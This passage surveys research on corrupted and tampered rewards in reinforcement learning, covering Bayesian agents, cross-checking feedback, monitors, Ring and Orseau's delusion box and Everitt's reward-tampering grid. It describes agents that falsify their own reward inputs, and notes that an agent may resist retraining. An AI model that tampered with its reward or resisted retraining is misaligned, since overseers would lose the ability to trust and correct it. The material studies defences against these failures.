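A natural response to corruption is to stop the agent from pursuing observed reward for its own sake. Everitt and colleagues define a Bayesian agent that instead maximises expected *true* reward. It starts with a prior over the worlds in the class and updates on what it observes, treating observed reward only as evidence. If it comes to believe that a state's high reward reading is probably false, it has no reason to go to that state.

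They prove that this agent can fail as badly as one that simply maximises observed reward. For any number n of risky states, with a limit of at least two corrupt ones, there is a class of worlds that satisfies both assumptions and in which the long-run regret of both agents is

1 − 1/n per step.

For ten risky states this is 0.9, and for a hundred it is 0.99.

A garden has ten risky cells that read 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The agent visits them all, updates its beliefs and settles on the cell with the highest expected true reward. Suppose this is the cell that reads 1.0. The class also contains a world where that cell is really worth 0.1, the cell that reads 0.1 is worth 1.0, and the other eight readings are correct. Only two cells are corrupt, and the environment is still easy because it has the same ten true rewards with two swapped. The agent sees the same readings in this world,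 so it settles on the same cell and earns 0.1 per step, while an agent that knew the true rewards would earn 1.0.

An agent that prefers a different cell still fails in some world in the class. If its prior makes very high readings suspect and it prefers the cell that reads 0.7, the class contains a world where that cell has a true reward of 0.1 and the cell that reads 0.1 has a true reward of 1.0. If its prior makes high readings so suspect that it prefers the cell that reads 0.1, it fails in the world where every reading is correct.

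The proof for the Bayesian agent needs one condition on the prior. In at least one world, after the agent has seen the reading in every state, one state must have a higher expected true reward than all the others. Nearly every prior satisfies this condition (the exceptions have measure zero). Some very even priors may leave several states tied for best in every world, and then the proof doesn't apply.

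The Bayesian agent is vulnerable because it settles on one cell. An agent that ignored its reward and divided its time evenly among the ten cells would do better in the worst case. In an easy environment, the worst cell is worth at least 0.1, the next at least 0.2 and so on, so the average is at least 0.55. The regret is therefore at most 0.45, half that of the Bayesian agent. A quantiliser refines this idea by picking at random among states that look good enough.

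### Real corruption has structure

Engineers may reasonably object to the no-free-lunch theorem that real sensors don't fail in every conceivable way, such as by inverting the reward of every state. The theorem on Bayesian agents addresses only one version of this objection. It shows that limiting the *number* of corrupt states is not enough to protect an agent that settles on the state it values most, but leaves open whether other restrictions on corruption would be enough.

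One candidate is a limit on the *size* of the error. If every observed reward is within ε of the true one, an agent that goes to the state with the highest reading loses at most 2ε of true reward per step, because it may overrate that state by ε and underrate the best one by ε. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a limit of this kind. For each prompt to a language model, the method minimises the worst regret over all true rewards within a set distance of the estimated ones. Everitt and colleagues considered the same assumption and rejected it because all their examples violate it. In the shower, the lagoon and the bucket, the reading is high and the true reward is close to zero.

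Even a small reward error can be exploited if the agent has enough policies to choose from. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems that Skalse and colleagues published in 2022. They call a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If the agent can vary its policy continuously in every direction, the observed and true rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies the same. With a finite list of policies, and a mild condition on which states they visit, there is always an imperfect observed reward that is safe to optimise. These theorems concern whether a harmful change of policy exists, not how much harm it does, which may be negligible when errors are below ε.

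A third kind of structure is more promising for the bucket. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes that true reward changes gradually from one state to its neighbours, while corrupt readings differ sharply from those nearby. Two states conflict if their observed rewards differ by more than the distance between them. The algorithm ranks states by how badly they conflict with the rest and marks them as corrupt, worst first, until no conflicts remain among the unmarked states. It then gives each marked state the lowest reward consistent with its trusted neighbours.

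The detection method was tested on two five-by-five grids where the true reward rises towards a goal in one corner. A few corrupt cells showed a reward of 11 when their true reward was 6. An agent using PPO, a standard learning algorithm, went straight to a corrupt corner and earned a true return of 48. With the detection step it earned 64, as much as an agent trained on the true reward, though it needed about twice as many episodes. The method guarantees an optimal policy only if some optimal route avoids every corrupt cell, but it also succeeded on the second grid, where the best route crossed corrupt cells.

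Smoothness rules out the mirror image, because a world with nearly every state corrupt would not have a few isolated spikes. It also decides between the bucket and the sprinkler by assumption. If stepping into a cell makes all the tomatoes look watered at once, the reading is an outlier and the algorithm would treat it as corrupt. This is correct if the cell holds a bucket, but it discards a real improvement if the cell holds a sprinkler that waters everything at once. The designer also has to supply the distance measure, and a poor choice could make the algorithm mark good states as corrupt.

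### Likelihood and good priors

Both theorems concern the worst case and don't account for how likely it is. The theorem on Bayesian agents doesn't answer this objection, because it is itself a worst-case result. In the ten-cell garden, suppose experience shows that the highest and lowest readings are swapped in 1% of gardens and that all readings are correct in the rest. Going to the cell that reads 1.0 then earns an average of 0.991 per step, while dividing time evenly among the cells earns 0.55. The even split halves the worst-case regret, but few people would give up that much average reward to guard against a 1% risk.

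Worst-case *regret* is also an imperfect measure of danger. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) criticises it for giving good and bad scenarios equal weight. A policy that minimises regret may give up performance in the worst scenario to gain more in the best one, and can offer less protection than trusting the forecast. The irrigation system worth 30 points had this effect, since it led a regret-minimising agent to enter what might have been a bucket. A lower bound on worst-case regret therefore does not guarantee a minimum level of harm, because some of that regret may come from missed gains.

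An agent needs a prior to assign likelihoods, but the theorem on Bayesian agents shows that almost no prior protects the agent in every world of the class. Priors are still useful, since an agent with the right one earns the best possible average. But it is hard to know that a prior is right, because rewards from the corrupt states can't confirm it.

A general preference for simple explanations may not be enough to replace that knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined a parallel problem, where an agent tries to work out what a person wants from what the person does. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. Someone who waters tomatoes may want them wet and plan well, or may want them dry and plan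 exactly backwards, and both accounts fit everything the person does. The half-of-maximum floor on worst-case regret also applies here, and a simplicity prior doesn't remove it, because describing the backwards version takes only a few extra symbols. Some of the simplest accounts are also uninformative, such as one where the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Parts of the argument are informal and depend on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language.

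The parallel with corrupted rewards isn't perfect. "No reading is corrupt" is a simpler hypothesis than its mirror image, so a simplicity prior would at least favour the honest world. But an agent with that prior would then tend to trust all its readings, including the one in the bucket. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) reaches a similarly modest result for the search problems behind the original no-free-lunch theorems. Under a prior that favours simple functions, the expected search time for a maximum still grows in proportion to the worst-case time as the search space gets larger, so the prior saves at most a constant factor.

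Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs assumptions about people that it can't derive from observing them. For corrupted rewards, the assumption can be simpler. If the agent can check one state's reward from several other states, for example, it can assume a limit on how many of those states give false readings. Everitt and colleagues note that this checking fails without such a limit, because all the readings could be wrong in the same way.

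## Checking a reading from another place or source

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such a state *self-observing*. If the observed reward is too high, nothing the agent observes in other states will contradict it.

A human gardener could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing under a bucket helps the tomatoes, and so learn about the reward in one state while in another. Everitt and colleagues added this option to the corrupt reward MDP and worked out when it is enough to recover the true reward.

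### Feedback about other states

With *decoupled feedback*, an agent can receive feedback about a state other than the one it is in. At each step in state s, it receives a randomly chosen state s′ and a reading R̂_s(s′), the reward that s′ appears to have from s. The reading is blank if the agent cannot observe the reward of s′ from s, and corrupt if it differs from the true reward R(s′).

An *observation graph* has an arrow from s to s′ if an agent in s can observe the reward of s′. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every arrow leads from a state to itself. With decoupled feedback, several states can have arrows to the bucket, and these states are its viewpoints.

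The limit on corruption still applies, but "corrupt" now describes the state where the agent receives a reading. At most q states are corrupt, and a reading received in one of them may be false no matter which state it is about. Readings received in any other state are either true or blank.

Everitt and colleagues give an example with two cells, each worth 0 or 1, of which at most one is corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the agent gets readings for both cells from each cell, and both sets show 0 for cell 1 and 1 for cell 2. With ordinary feedback, it reads 0 in cell 1 and 1 in cell 2, but has no second reading of either.

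| True rewards (cell 1, cell 2) | Cells that must be corrupt, ordinary feedback | Cells that must be corrupt, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | none | none |
| 0, 0 | cell 2 | both |
| 1, 1 | cell 1 | both |
| 1, 0 | both | both |

Since at most one cell is corrupt, ordinary feedback rules out only the last row and leaves three possibilities. Decoupled feedback leaves only the first row, so the agent can infer both true rewards.

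This worked because the two viewpoints agreed. If they had disagreed about cell 1, the agent would have known that one of them was corrupt, but not which.

### A majority vote among viewpoints

The general theorem requires enough viewpoints to settle any disagreement. It says that an agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward from either

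- at least one safe state, or
- more than 2q states.

A reading from a safe state is correct by assumption. Without one, the agent needs readings from more than 2q viewpoints, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. At most q of these readings are false, so more than q are true. The true readings all give the same number, so that number wins a majority vote. With exactly 2q viewpoints, q false readings could agree on a wrong number and tie the vote. So if one state may be corrupt, the agent needs three viewpoints.

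The rest of the proof shows that the agent will eventually collect all these readings. The environment has no traps, so even an agent that wanders at random keeps returning to every viewpoint until it has seen a reading for every state. The expected time is at most

4D × |A|^(2D) × |S|³,

where |A| is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states, and D is the longest expected journey between two states by the best route. For a five-by-five grid with four moves, D is 8 and the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps. This proves that the time is finite but is useless as an estimate, since an agent that walked straight to each viewpoint would need far fewer steps.

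A second theorem shows that, under the same conditions, the Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward has *sublinear regret*, meaning its average regret per step falls towards zero. With ordinary feedback, the same agent could lose 0.9 per step forever in the garden with ten risky cells.

The proof compares this agent with a policy that explores until it has identified the true rewards and then runs UCRL2, a standard algorithm whose regret grows only slightly faster than the square root of time. The Bayesian agent must do at least as well as this policy on average over its own prior. If it kept losing a fixed amount per step in any world with positive prior probability, its average would eventually fall below the policy's.

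The theorem puts no useful limit on how much the agent loses while exploring. It also assumes that the agent can recover from any visit, which would be false if time under the bucket killed the plants.

The agent may need fewer than three viewpoints per state. Everitt and colleagues note that it could also work out which states are corrupt and exclude them. For example, if a reading from the shed contradicts one from a safe state, the agent can ignore the shed from then on. If q was 1, every other viewpoint is then reliable.

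### Which kinds of feedback meet the condition

With ordinary rewards, each state's reward is observed only from that state. This meets the condition only if every state is safe or q is zero, which means there is no corruption.

Occasional careful evaluation by a person can provide a reliable reading from a single safe state. Suppose the agent returns to the laboratory, which is a safe state, and learns there how its owner rates an episode spent under the bucket. It then has the one reliable reading about the bucket that it needs.

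Riedl and Harrison proposed in 2016 that agents could learn human values from stories. A story can describe almost any state, and the agent can hear it in many places, so each state could have far more than 2q viewpoints. The agent might find a place where it hears only stories about its own greatness, but that place would be just one corrupt viewpoint among many.

Learning from human actions is a borderline case. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent infers the true reward by watching a person who knows it. An action mainly provides information about the states it could lead to next, so the agent may be able to learn about a state's reward from only a few states, all nearby.

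Everitt and colleagues show how this can fail with two states. The agent can move to either state by itself, or it can wait, in which case the person's action influences where it goes. Whenever it waits in state 2, it sees the person choose the action that favours state 2, and it then ends up in each state half the time. Two explanations fit:

- The person wants the agent in state 2, but the action keeps it there only half the time. Nothing is corrupt.
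- The person wants the agent in state 1, and the action succeeds only half the time. State 2 is corrupt, so the agent misperceives which action the person took.

Both explanations predict the same observations. The agent learns nothing about the person's wishes in state 1, because the effects of the person's action there don't depend on those wishes. If the agent thinks corruption is less likely than no corruption, it will settle in state 2. If the second explanation is true, settling there gives it the highest possible regret.

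The agent in this example ended up in the wrong state even though it treated human actions only as evidence and so had no incentive to distort them. Some safety researchers had argued that this makes such agents invulnerable to corruption. Everitt and colleagues concede that misleading this agent took a much more elaborate construction than misleading an ordinary one, so it may be less vulnerable in practice.

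They recommend combining several kinds of feedback, as people do when learning values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

### When the viewpoints share a fault

The majority vote relies on most viewpoints being free of corruption. This is plausible for a bucket or a dirty lens, which distorts what the agent observes in one place. But if the owner believes that the bucket is a sprinkler, the agent will get the same wrong answer in the kitchen, the shed and the laboratory, and the majority vote will be wrong. Everitt and colleagues accept that irrational behaviour, biased stories and mistaken evaluations need different assumptions. If there is no limit on corruption, the no-free-lunch result applies again.

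Suppose each of three viewpoints is wrong 10% of the time about whether the tomatoes are wet. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If their errors have the same cause, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and a hundred viewpoints would be no better than one. A second camera on the same pole therefore helps less than a moisture sensor in the soil, even if the camera is more accurate.

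An experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) supports this. Simulated monitors with random errors suppressed reward hacking at least as well as realistic monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

Like the model, the theorem also assumes that the agent knows its state and that corruption never changes. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when these assumptions fail, for example if an agent could build its own bucket.

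### Using neighbouring states to find a false reading

The detection method of Mancuso and colleagues gets a cross-check from ordinary rewards, without a second source. It looks for states that conflict, meaning that their observed rewards differ by more than the distance between them. It is certain to find every corrupt state if the corruption is *spiky*, which requires three conditions:

- At least one state is not corrupt.
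- The true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them.
- Every corrupt state conflicts more with the uncorrupted states than any uncorrupted state conflicts with all the states together.

To measure how badly a state conflicts with others, the designer can count the conflicts or add up their sizes.

Under the third condition, the algorithm ranks every corrupt state ahead of every uncorrupted one when it sorts states by conflict. Uncorrupted states never conflict with each other, so the algorithm stops once it has marked every corrupt state.

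In one of the test grids, the true reward falls from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far edges, and distance is the number of moves between cells. Two corners are corrupt and show 11 instead of their true reward of 6. Each conflicts with eight uncorrupted cells, while no uncorrupted cell conflicts with more than two others. Once the algorithm has marked the corners as corrupt, the rewards of neighbouring cells limit what the corners' true rewards can be. Each corner has one neighbour with a reward of 7, so its own must be at least 6, and another with a reward of 6, so its own can be at most 7.

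These limits lead to a bound on regret. Suppose the agent gives every corrupt state its upper limit and follows the policy that then looks best. Its regret is at most the expected sum, over the states it visits, of

upper limit − lower limit,

because it can't have overrated its policy by more than that. The difference is zero in trusted states and 1 in the corrupt corners, so each visit to a corner adds at most 1 to the bound.

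Mancuso and colleagues admit that the bound can be as large as the gap between the best and worst possible returns. They suggest that when a supervisor can reveal only a few true rewards, the agent could query the state whose true reward would lower the bound most, but they did not test this.

The method is certain to succeed when some optimal policy avoids every corrupt state, because the lower limits give that policy its full value and never overstate the value of any other.

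The algorithm needs to compare all the states, but an agent in training sees only one run at a time. The version used in the experiments looks for conflicts within each run, so it is certain to work only if the third condition holds within every possible run, which is a much stronger requirement. For example, a run spent entirely in a corrupt region would contain no conflicts.

In the grid described above, the agent with detection needed about 57,000 episodes to learn with corrupt rewards but only about 32,000 with true ones, close to a standard agent's 31,000, so false alarms did not cause the slowdown. The researchers suspect it learned slowly because good and bad policies differed less in reward after the correction, but they warn that the episode counts are noisy.

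The method cannot detect corruption that changes gradually from cell to cell. If something inflated the readings a little more with each step towards the bucket, neighbouring readings would still agree and the algorithm would not flag them.

### Rewards that the agent cannot always see

An agent that rejects a false reading may be left with no reward for that state. Research on *monitored MDPs* deals with missing rewards, including those the agent can see only by accepting a penalty. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) separates the environment, which produces the true reward, from a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards. For example, the agent may be able to switch the monitor on and off, and receive a negative reward for each step while it is on.

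The agent should maximise the total reward from both parts, including rewards it doesn't see. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, the spill is as bad as it would be if the owner were watching.

The theory assumes a *truthful* monitor, which shows either the true reward or a blank. The bucket is not truthful, so these methods could help only after some other check had identified its readings as false. Parisi and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when a monitor is not truthful. An agent can go round a loop that loses 10 points and gains 2, or one that loses 1 and gains 1. If the monitor clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the two loops look equally good.

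The researchers prove that an agent can learn the best policy if the monitor never shows a false reward, every reward is visible under some conditions, and the agent can get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other. The result depends on how the agent treats a missing reward. The researchers compared five methods in three-by-three grids, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, each step of monitoring carried a penalty of 0.2, and some cells in two of the three grids carried a penalty of 10. In the hardest grid, the agent had to press a button to turn the monitor on or off.

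| How the agent treats a missing reward | What it learned |
|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | Crossed the −10 cells unmonitored and paid to see the reward at the goal |
| Ignores that step | Kept paying for monitoring, and moved at random when the monitor was off in the button grid |
| Learns task and monitor values separately, then adds them | Best policy in two grids, but walked into a wall in the button grid |
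| Learns them separately and puts the task first | Best policy in two grids, but left the monitor on in the button grid |
| Uses the average reward it has seen for the same state and action | Best policy in all three grids |

The last method works because the true reward doesn't depend on whether the monitor is on. Once the agent has taken a penalty to see that a cell gives a reward of −10, it knows to avoid that cell even when the monitor is off. It learns more slowly than an agent that always sees the rewards, which learned up to twice as fast when rewards were noisy.

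### Paying to see a reward

An agent may have to accept a guaranteed loss to see a reward at all. This is a problem for *optimistic* algorithms, a standard approach to exploration, because they assume an untried option is excellent until they observe a reward that shows otherwise.

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, describe a corridor with a small coin close to the agent and a large one at the far end. The agent sees a coin's value only if it first presses a button, which loses it points. An optimistic agent never presses the button. Both coins still look equally valuable to it, so it always takes the nearer one and never learns what either is worth.

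Their alternative separates exploring from collecting reward. The agent finds the state and action that it has tried least often, N times so far, and calculates (log t) / N, where t is the number of steps taken. If the result is above a set threshold, the agent goes to that state and tries the action, even if it expects a loss. Otherwise it follows its best current policy. It explores less over time but never stops completely. They prove that the agent converges to the best policy even when some rewards are visible only under certain conditions.

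### Rewards that never become visible

Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does, for example because no sensor covers part of the garden. Many reward functions then fit everything the agent can observe. For this case, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a worst-case rule, a form of maximin. The agent plans as if every reward it has never seen had the lowest possible value.

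If it did this from the start, it would avoid places whose rewards it could have seen with a little more effort. The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In one kind the agent pursues reward under the pessimistic assumption, and in the other it tries to see rewards that it has not yet seen. After n failed attempts to see a reward, its optimistic estimate of the chance of success on the next attempt is

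1 − e^(−β/n),

where β sets how persistent it is. With β = 3, the estimate is 95% after one failure and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove a limit on how many steps the agent spends doing noticeably worse than the best worst-case policy. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If the monitor works only one time in twenty, the limit is twenty times higher than if it always works. They also show that no algorithm can substantially improve on this dependence on ρ.

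In one test grid, the agent had to reach a treasure while avoiding cells whose rewards it could never see. The new algorithm learned this even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time. It needed about 30% fewer steps when it knew in advance how the monitor worked. The earlier method from *Beyond Optimism* kept entering those cells because nothing corrected its random initial guesses about their rewards. Across 48 benchmarks, the new algorithm did better in 43 and about as well in the other five.

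The comparison in that grid favours pessimism because the hidden cells really did deduct 10 points each. The team's own illustration shows the opposite risk, where an agent that can't see what lies to its left assumes a snake is there and settles for gold bars, even if the hidden object is a more valuable treasure chest. In the garden, an agent that could never see the reward for using the unfamiliar cell would avoid that cell whether it held a bucket or a sprinkler.

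### Learning from the monitored half of a room

An agent can sometimes do better by generalising from the rewards it has seen than by assuming the worst about hidden ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated plant-watering robot. The robot earned 1 point for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one, but it saw these rewards only in the left half of the room. A neural network learned to predict the reward from what the robot saw there.

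The robot also watered plants properly in the right half. By the earlier definition this problem is unsolvable, because nothing the robot observes rules out a different reward for watering on the right. The network treated plants on both sides alike, which happened to be correct.

The researchers then put cacti in the right half only. Watering a cactus lost the robot a point, but it never saw this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, even though the cacti looked different. The network's average squared error was about two billion times larger for hidden rewards than for visible ones, largely because it predicted the visible ones almost perfectly. Its accuracy on visible rewards was no evidence that it was right about the cacti.

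To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 networks on the monitored rewards. The networks started from different random settings, so their predictions about unfamiliar plants tended to differ. The training procedure repeatedly drew ten networks and improved the policy using either the lowest predicted return or the average of the lowest five.

In this experiment, the monitored half contained ordinary plants and cacti, while the other half also contained new kinds of plant. With a single network, the robot watered one new kind about four times per episode. Both cautious versions reduced this to about a fifth, and they watered ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often. The researchers point out that an ensemble of networks is often more accurate than a single one, which may explain that gain. The caution depends on the networks disagreeing, so drawing ten of them would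 not have revealed a mistake they all made about a new plant.

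## Rewarding the state of the world instead of the sensor reading

Another approach is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the state of the world instead of on what it observes. If the agent in the tomato garden were rewarded for how wet it believed the plants to be, it would gain nothing from the bucket, provided it knew how the bucket affects its view.

### The delusion box

The problem is most severe for an agent that fully controls its own inputs. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gives an imaginary agent a *delusion box*, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. Each action has two parts, a move in the world and a program for the box. The program converts the true observation into what the agent receives. The initial program leaves the observation unchanged.

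Ring and Orseau asked what four idealised agents with unlimited computing power would do with the box:

- A *reinforcement-learning* agent programs it to show the maximum reward at every step.
- A *goal-seeking* agent, whose goal is defined by what it observes, programs it to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
- A *prediction-seeking* agent, which scores by predicting its next observation, makes the box produce a predictable sequence.
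- A *knowledge-seeking* agent tries to rule out as many theories of the world as it can. It does not keep using the box, because the output of its own program teaches it too little.

For the first agent they derive a threshold. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it would earn honestly if so. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if every world without a box gave full reward. The agent therefore uses the box once

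P > 1/(2 − r).

The threshold is 67% with an honest reward of 0.5 and 91% with an honest reward of 0.9. An agent that already does well needs to be more certain, but it can become as certain as necessary by exploring. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not complete proofs.

Up to this point, the agents risked nothing by falsifying their inputs. Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's program, so an agent that can't see a threat coming may lose its ability to earn utility. That gives it some reason to keep its sensors accurate. The reinforcement-learning agent can falsify its reward alone and leave the rest of its observations accurate. In a simplified case, its best policy is the same as that of an agent that wants only to survive. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they must weigh the benefit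 of falsifying them against the risk of missing a threat. A goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place first and then turn on the delusion box.

Like sharing a sensor with the reward function, this protects only the readings the agent needs, and the readings it needs to survive may be unrelated to the tomatoes.

### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and colleagues study a milder version in their work on reward tampering. In their rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent's task is to push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area.

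Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. Another tile adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. An ordinary agent gets the most observed reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

The researchers draw the problem as a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to the ones it can influence. Two routes lead from an action to the reward:

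- action → state of the world → observation → reward;
- action → relationship between world and observation → observation → reward.

The designer wants the agent to use the first route, and the second is tampering. If a diagram like this has no tampering route, that proves the agent has no incentive to tamper, but the presence of a route doesn't prove that the agent has such an incentive, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

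### Rewarding the whole history

One remedy is to calculate the reward from every action and observation so far. If the agent follows a deterministic policy, this history shows exactly what it did. So if some deterministic policy reliably completes the task, a designer can write a reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. In the grid, the policy is to move one step up, move one step right, and then stop. An agent that went to collect fake diamonds would receive no reward.

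This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but as Everitt and colleagues admit, anyone who could write it could usually just program the policy. A useful reward function has to reward success even when the agent achieves it in a way the designer didn't plan. In the garden, for example, the reward function could count no more newly wet tomatoes than the agent has stepped on. The agent would then gain nothing from the bucket, but it would also get no credit for turning on a sprinkler.

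A history-based reward also can't prevent the agent from replacing the reward function, since the old function no longer penalises the agent once it has been replaced. Everitt and colleagues suggest adding a separate safeguard, such as having the agent judge its plans by its current reward function rather than the one it would have later.

### Rewarding the agent's beliefs

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a second remedy, based on how people avoid fooling themselves. He could not see his dogs as he wrote, but from his mental model of the world he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and judged them to be reasonably happy. Watching a film changes what he sees without changing that model, because he knows it is a film.

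Hibbard's agent works in two steps. It first learns a model q of its environment from its observations and actions. It then gives a history h the utility

Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z),

where the sum is over the possible sequences z of hidden states, and u is the value of each one. This is the expected value of the real situation, given everything the agent has seen and done. Including the actions is essential. An agent that knows it has turned on a delusion box can discount what it sees afterwards.

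One of his examples has a switch, visible to the agent, that takes a random position every four steps and stays there in between. The agent earns 1 point whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it keeps the delusion box on, it has to guess and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

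Hibbard's general explanation is that the agent has to keep observing because it needs accurate estimates to score well. This does not hold in a fully predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observations. Hibbard also concedes that he offers examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents. Both examples reward the agent for knowing the state, which makes information unusually valuable.

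By the rules of probability, the average of the beliefs an agent might hold after a reading equals the belief it holds before. An agent rewarded in proportion to its belief that the tomatoes are wet therefore can't expect to gain by manipulating evidence, as long as its model describes the manipulation correctly. To expect more reward, it has to make wet tomatoes more likely. A reward with a cut-off would weaken this protection. An agent that gets 1 point whenever its belief exceeds 90% would have a reason to avoid any further reading that might lower that belief.

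Hibbard proves that the agent won't change its goal to one that the box satisfies. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement by its current goal, and that nothing else can alter its program.

Someone still has to state the goal in terms of a model that the agent hasn't learned yet. Hibbard suggests writing a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and having the agent find the matching parts of its model, but the agent may find no match or the wrong one. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the need to specify the goal by hand the main drawback of such agents, and proposes using the reward signal as evidence about the true goal. But this brings back the problem from the corrupt reward MDP, where an agent that treated reward as evidence could still fail badly with only two corrupt states.

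### A GPS that shows "arrived"

Consider the self-driving car with a bug in its GPS receiver. Suppose its cameras and its record of the journey give a 1% chance that it has reached its destination. The GPS then shows "arrived", which is 99% likely if the car really is there. Let f be the chance of the same reading if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the car's new belief is

(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × f).

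| Chance of a false "arrived" in the car's model (f) | Belief that it has arrived |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 90.9% |

If the reward equals the belief, a car with the first sensor model gains almost nothing from the false reading and keeps driving. A car with the last model gets a reward of 0.91 for stopping where it is. The only difference between the two cases is the sensor model.

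Distrusting the GPS leads to a worse decision if the GPS was working. A car that uses the first model will assign only a 1.1% probability to having arrived, even when it has, and will drive past its destination.

The car could estimate f from experience. If the GPS had falsely shown "arrived" in one of every 1,000 ordinary checks, the estimate for ordinary driving would be 0.1%. That estimate would be badly wrong once the car had learned to trigger the bug, because the GPS would then show "arrived" wherever the car was. The model therefore needs a separate value of f for each thing the car can do to its receiver. When the bug is triggered, the reading is equally likely whether or not the car has arrived, so the belief should stay at 1%.

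The car can learn that figure only if it sometimes gets accurate information about where it was. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about models that learn by predicting observations. Keeping track of the real task improves such a model's predictions only if some possible future observation would reveal that task. The rocks-and-diamonds grid meets this condition because the agent can clear its lens, and the garden meets it because the agent can step out of the bucket. A car whose only evidence of arrival came from a permanently faulty GPS would not meet it, so the designer would have to specify the sensor model by hand.

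Hibbard's approach also depends on an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this, but argues that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler failures than wireheading (tampering with its own reward), such as a person mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair reply for an agent whose whole model is poor, but it is less reassuring for the car, whose model could be excellent on the road and wrong only about one bug.

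### How retraining can change the meaning of a belief

A belief-based reward function takes the agent's beliefs as input, and in a learning system those beliefs are just a list of numbers. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two possible states, where one predictive model represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1) and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the designer wants state 1 and so sets the reward equal to the first number. If retraining replaces the first model with the second, the reward for the same belief falls from 0.9 to 0.1 even though the world hasn't changed, and the agent now gets more reward by aiming for state 2.

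If the agent takes the coming change into account when planning, it may try to prevent the retraining, since its future self would otherwise work against its present aims. It could also accept the new model and try to have the reward function updated to match. Everitt and colleagues describe a design in which the agent plans as if it will always use its current model. This agent has no incentive to influence the model, so it does not resist retraining, but it may later undo its own work.

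The second design removes the incentive only if the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world solely through the agent's actions. It also doesn't guarantee that the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. If the function mistakenly scores some unusual belief as success, the agent can earn reward by coming to hold that belief. Everitt and colleagues argue that the numbers representing the beliefs at least keep a stable meaning when the agent doesn't tamper with its model, so a designer could in principle learn to interpret them.

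### Reward machines with unreliable detectors

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) built a system that rewards beliefs. It uses a *reward machine*, a kind of flowchart that tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached. In one task, the agent has to fetch coffee and then go to an office. Reaching the office earns a reward only if the agent already has the coffee, so the machine has to record whether it does. The machine moves between stages when detectors register events such as "coffee".

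Most earlier methods for learning these machines assume perfect detectors. The new system, Prob-IRM, works as follows:

1. It uses Bayes' rule to turn each detector reading into a probability that the event happened.
2. It keeps a probability for each stage of the task, and gives these to the policy along with the agent's ordinary observations.
3. At each step it pays the increase in the probability that the task is complete, minus the increase in the probability that it has failed.
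4. It learns the machine itself from past episodes. For each episode it draws ten plausible versions of what happened, and a logic program looks for a simple machine that explains as many of them as possible, giving likelier ones more weight.
5. It compares its final belief with the true outcome of each episode, and learns a new machine if the average mismatch is too large.

The first step matters even with good detectors. The office is a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee. If the coffee detector is right 99% of the time both in cells with coffee and in cells without it, a detection means only a 65% chance of coffee, because any of the 106 cells without coffee could produce a false alarm.

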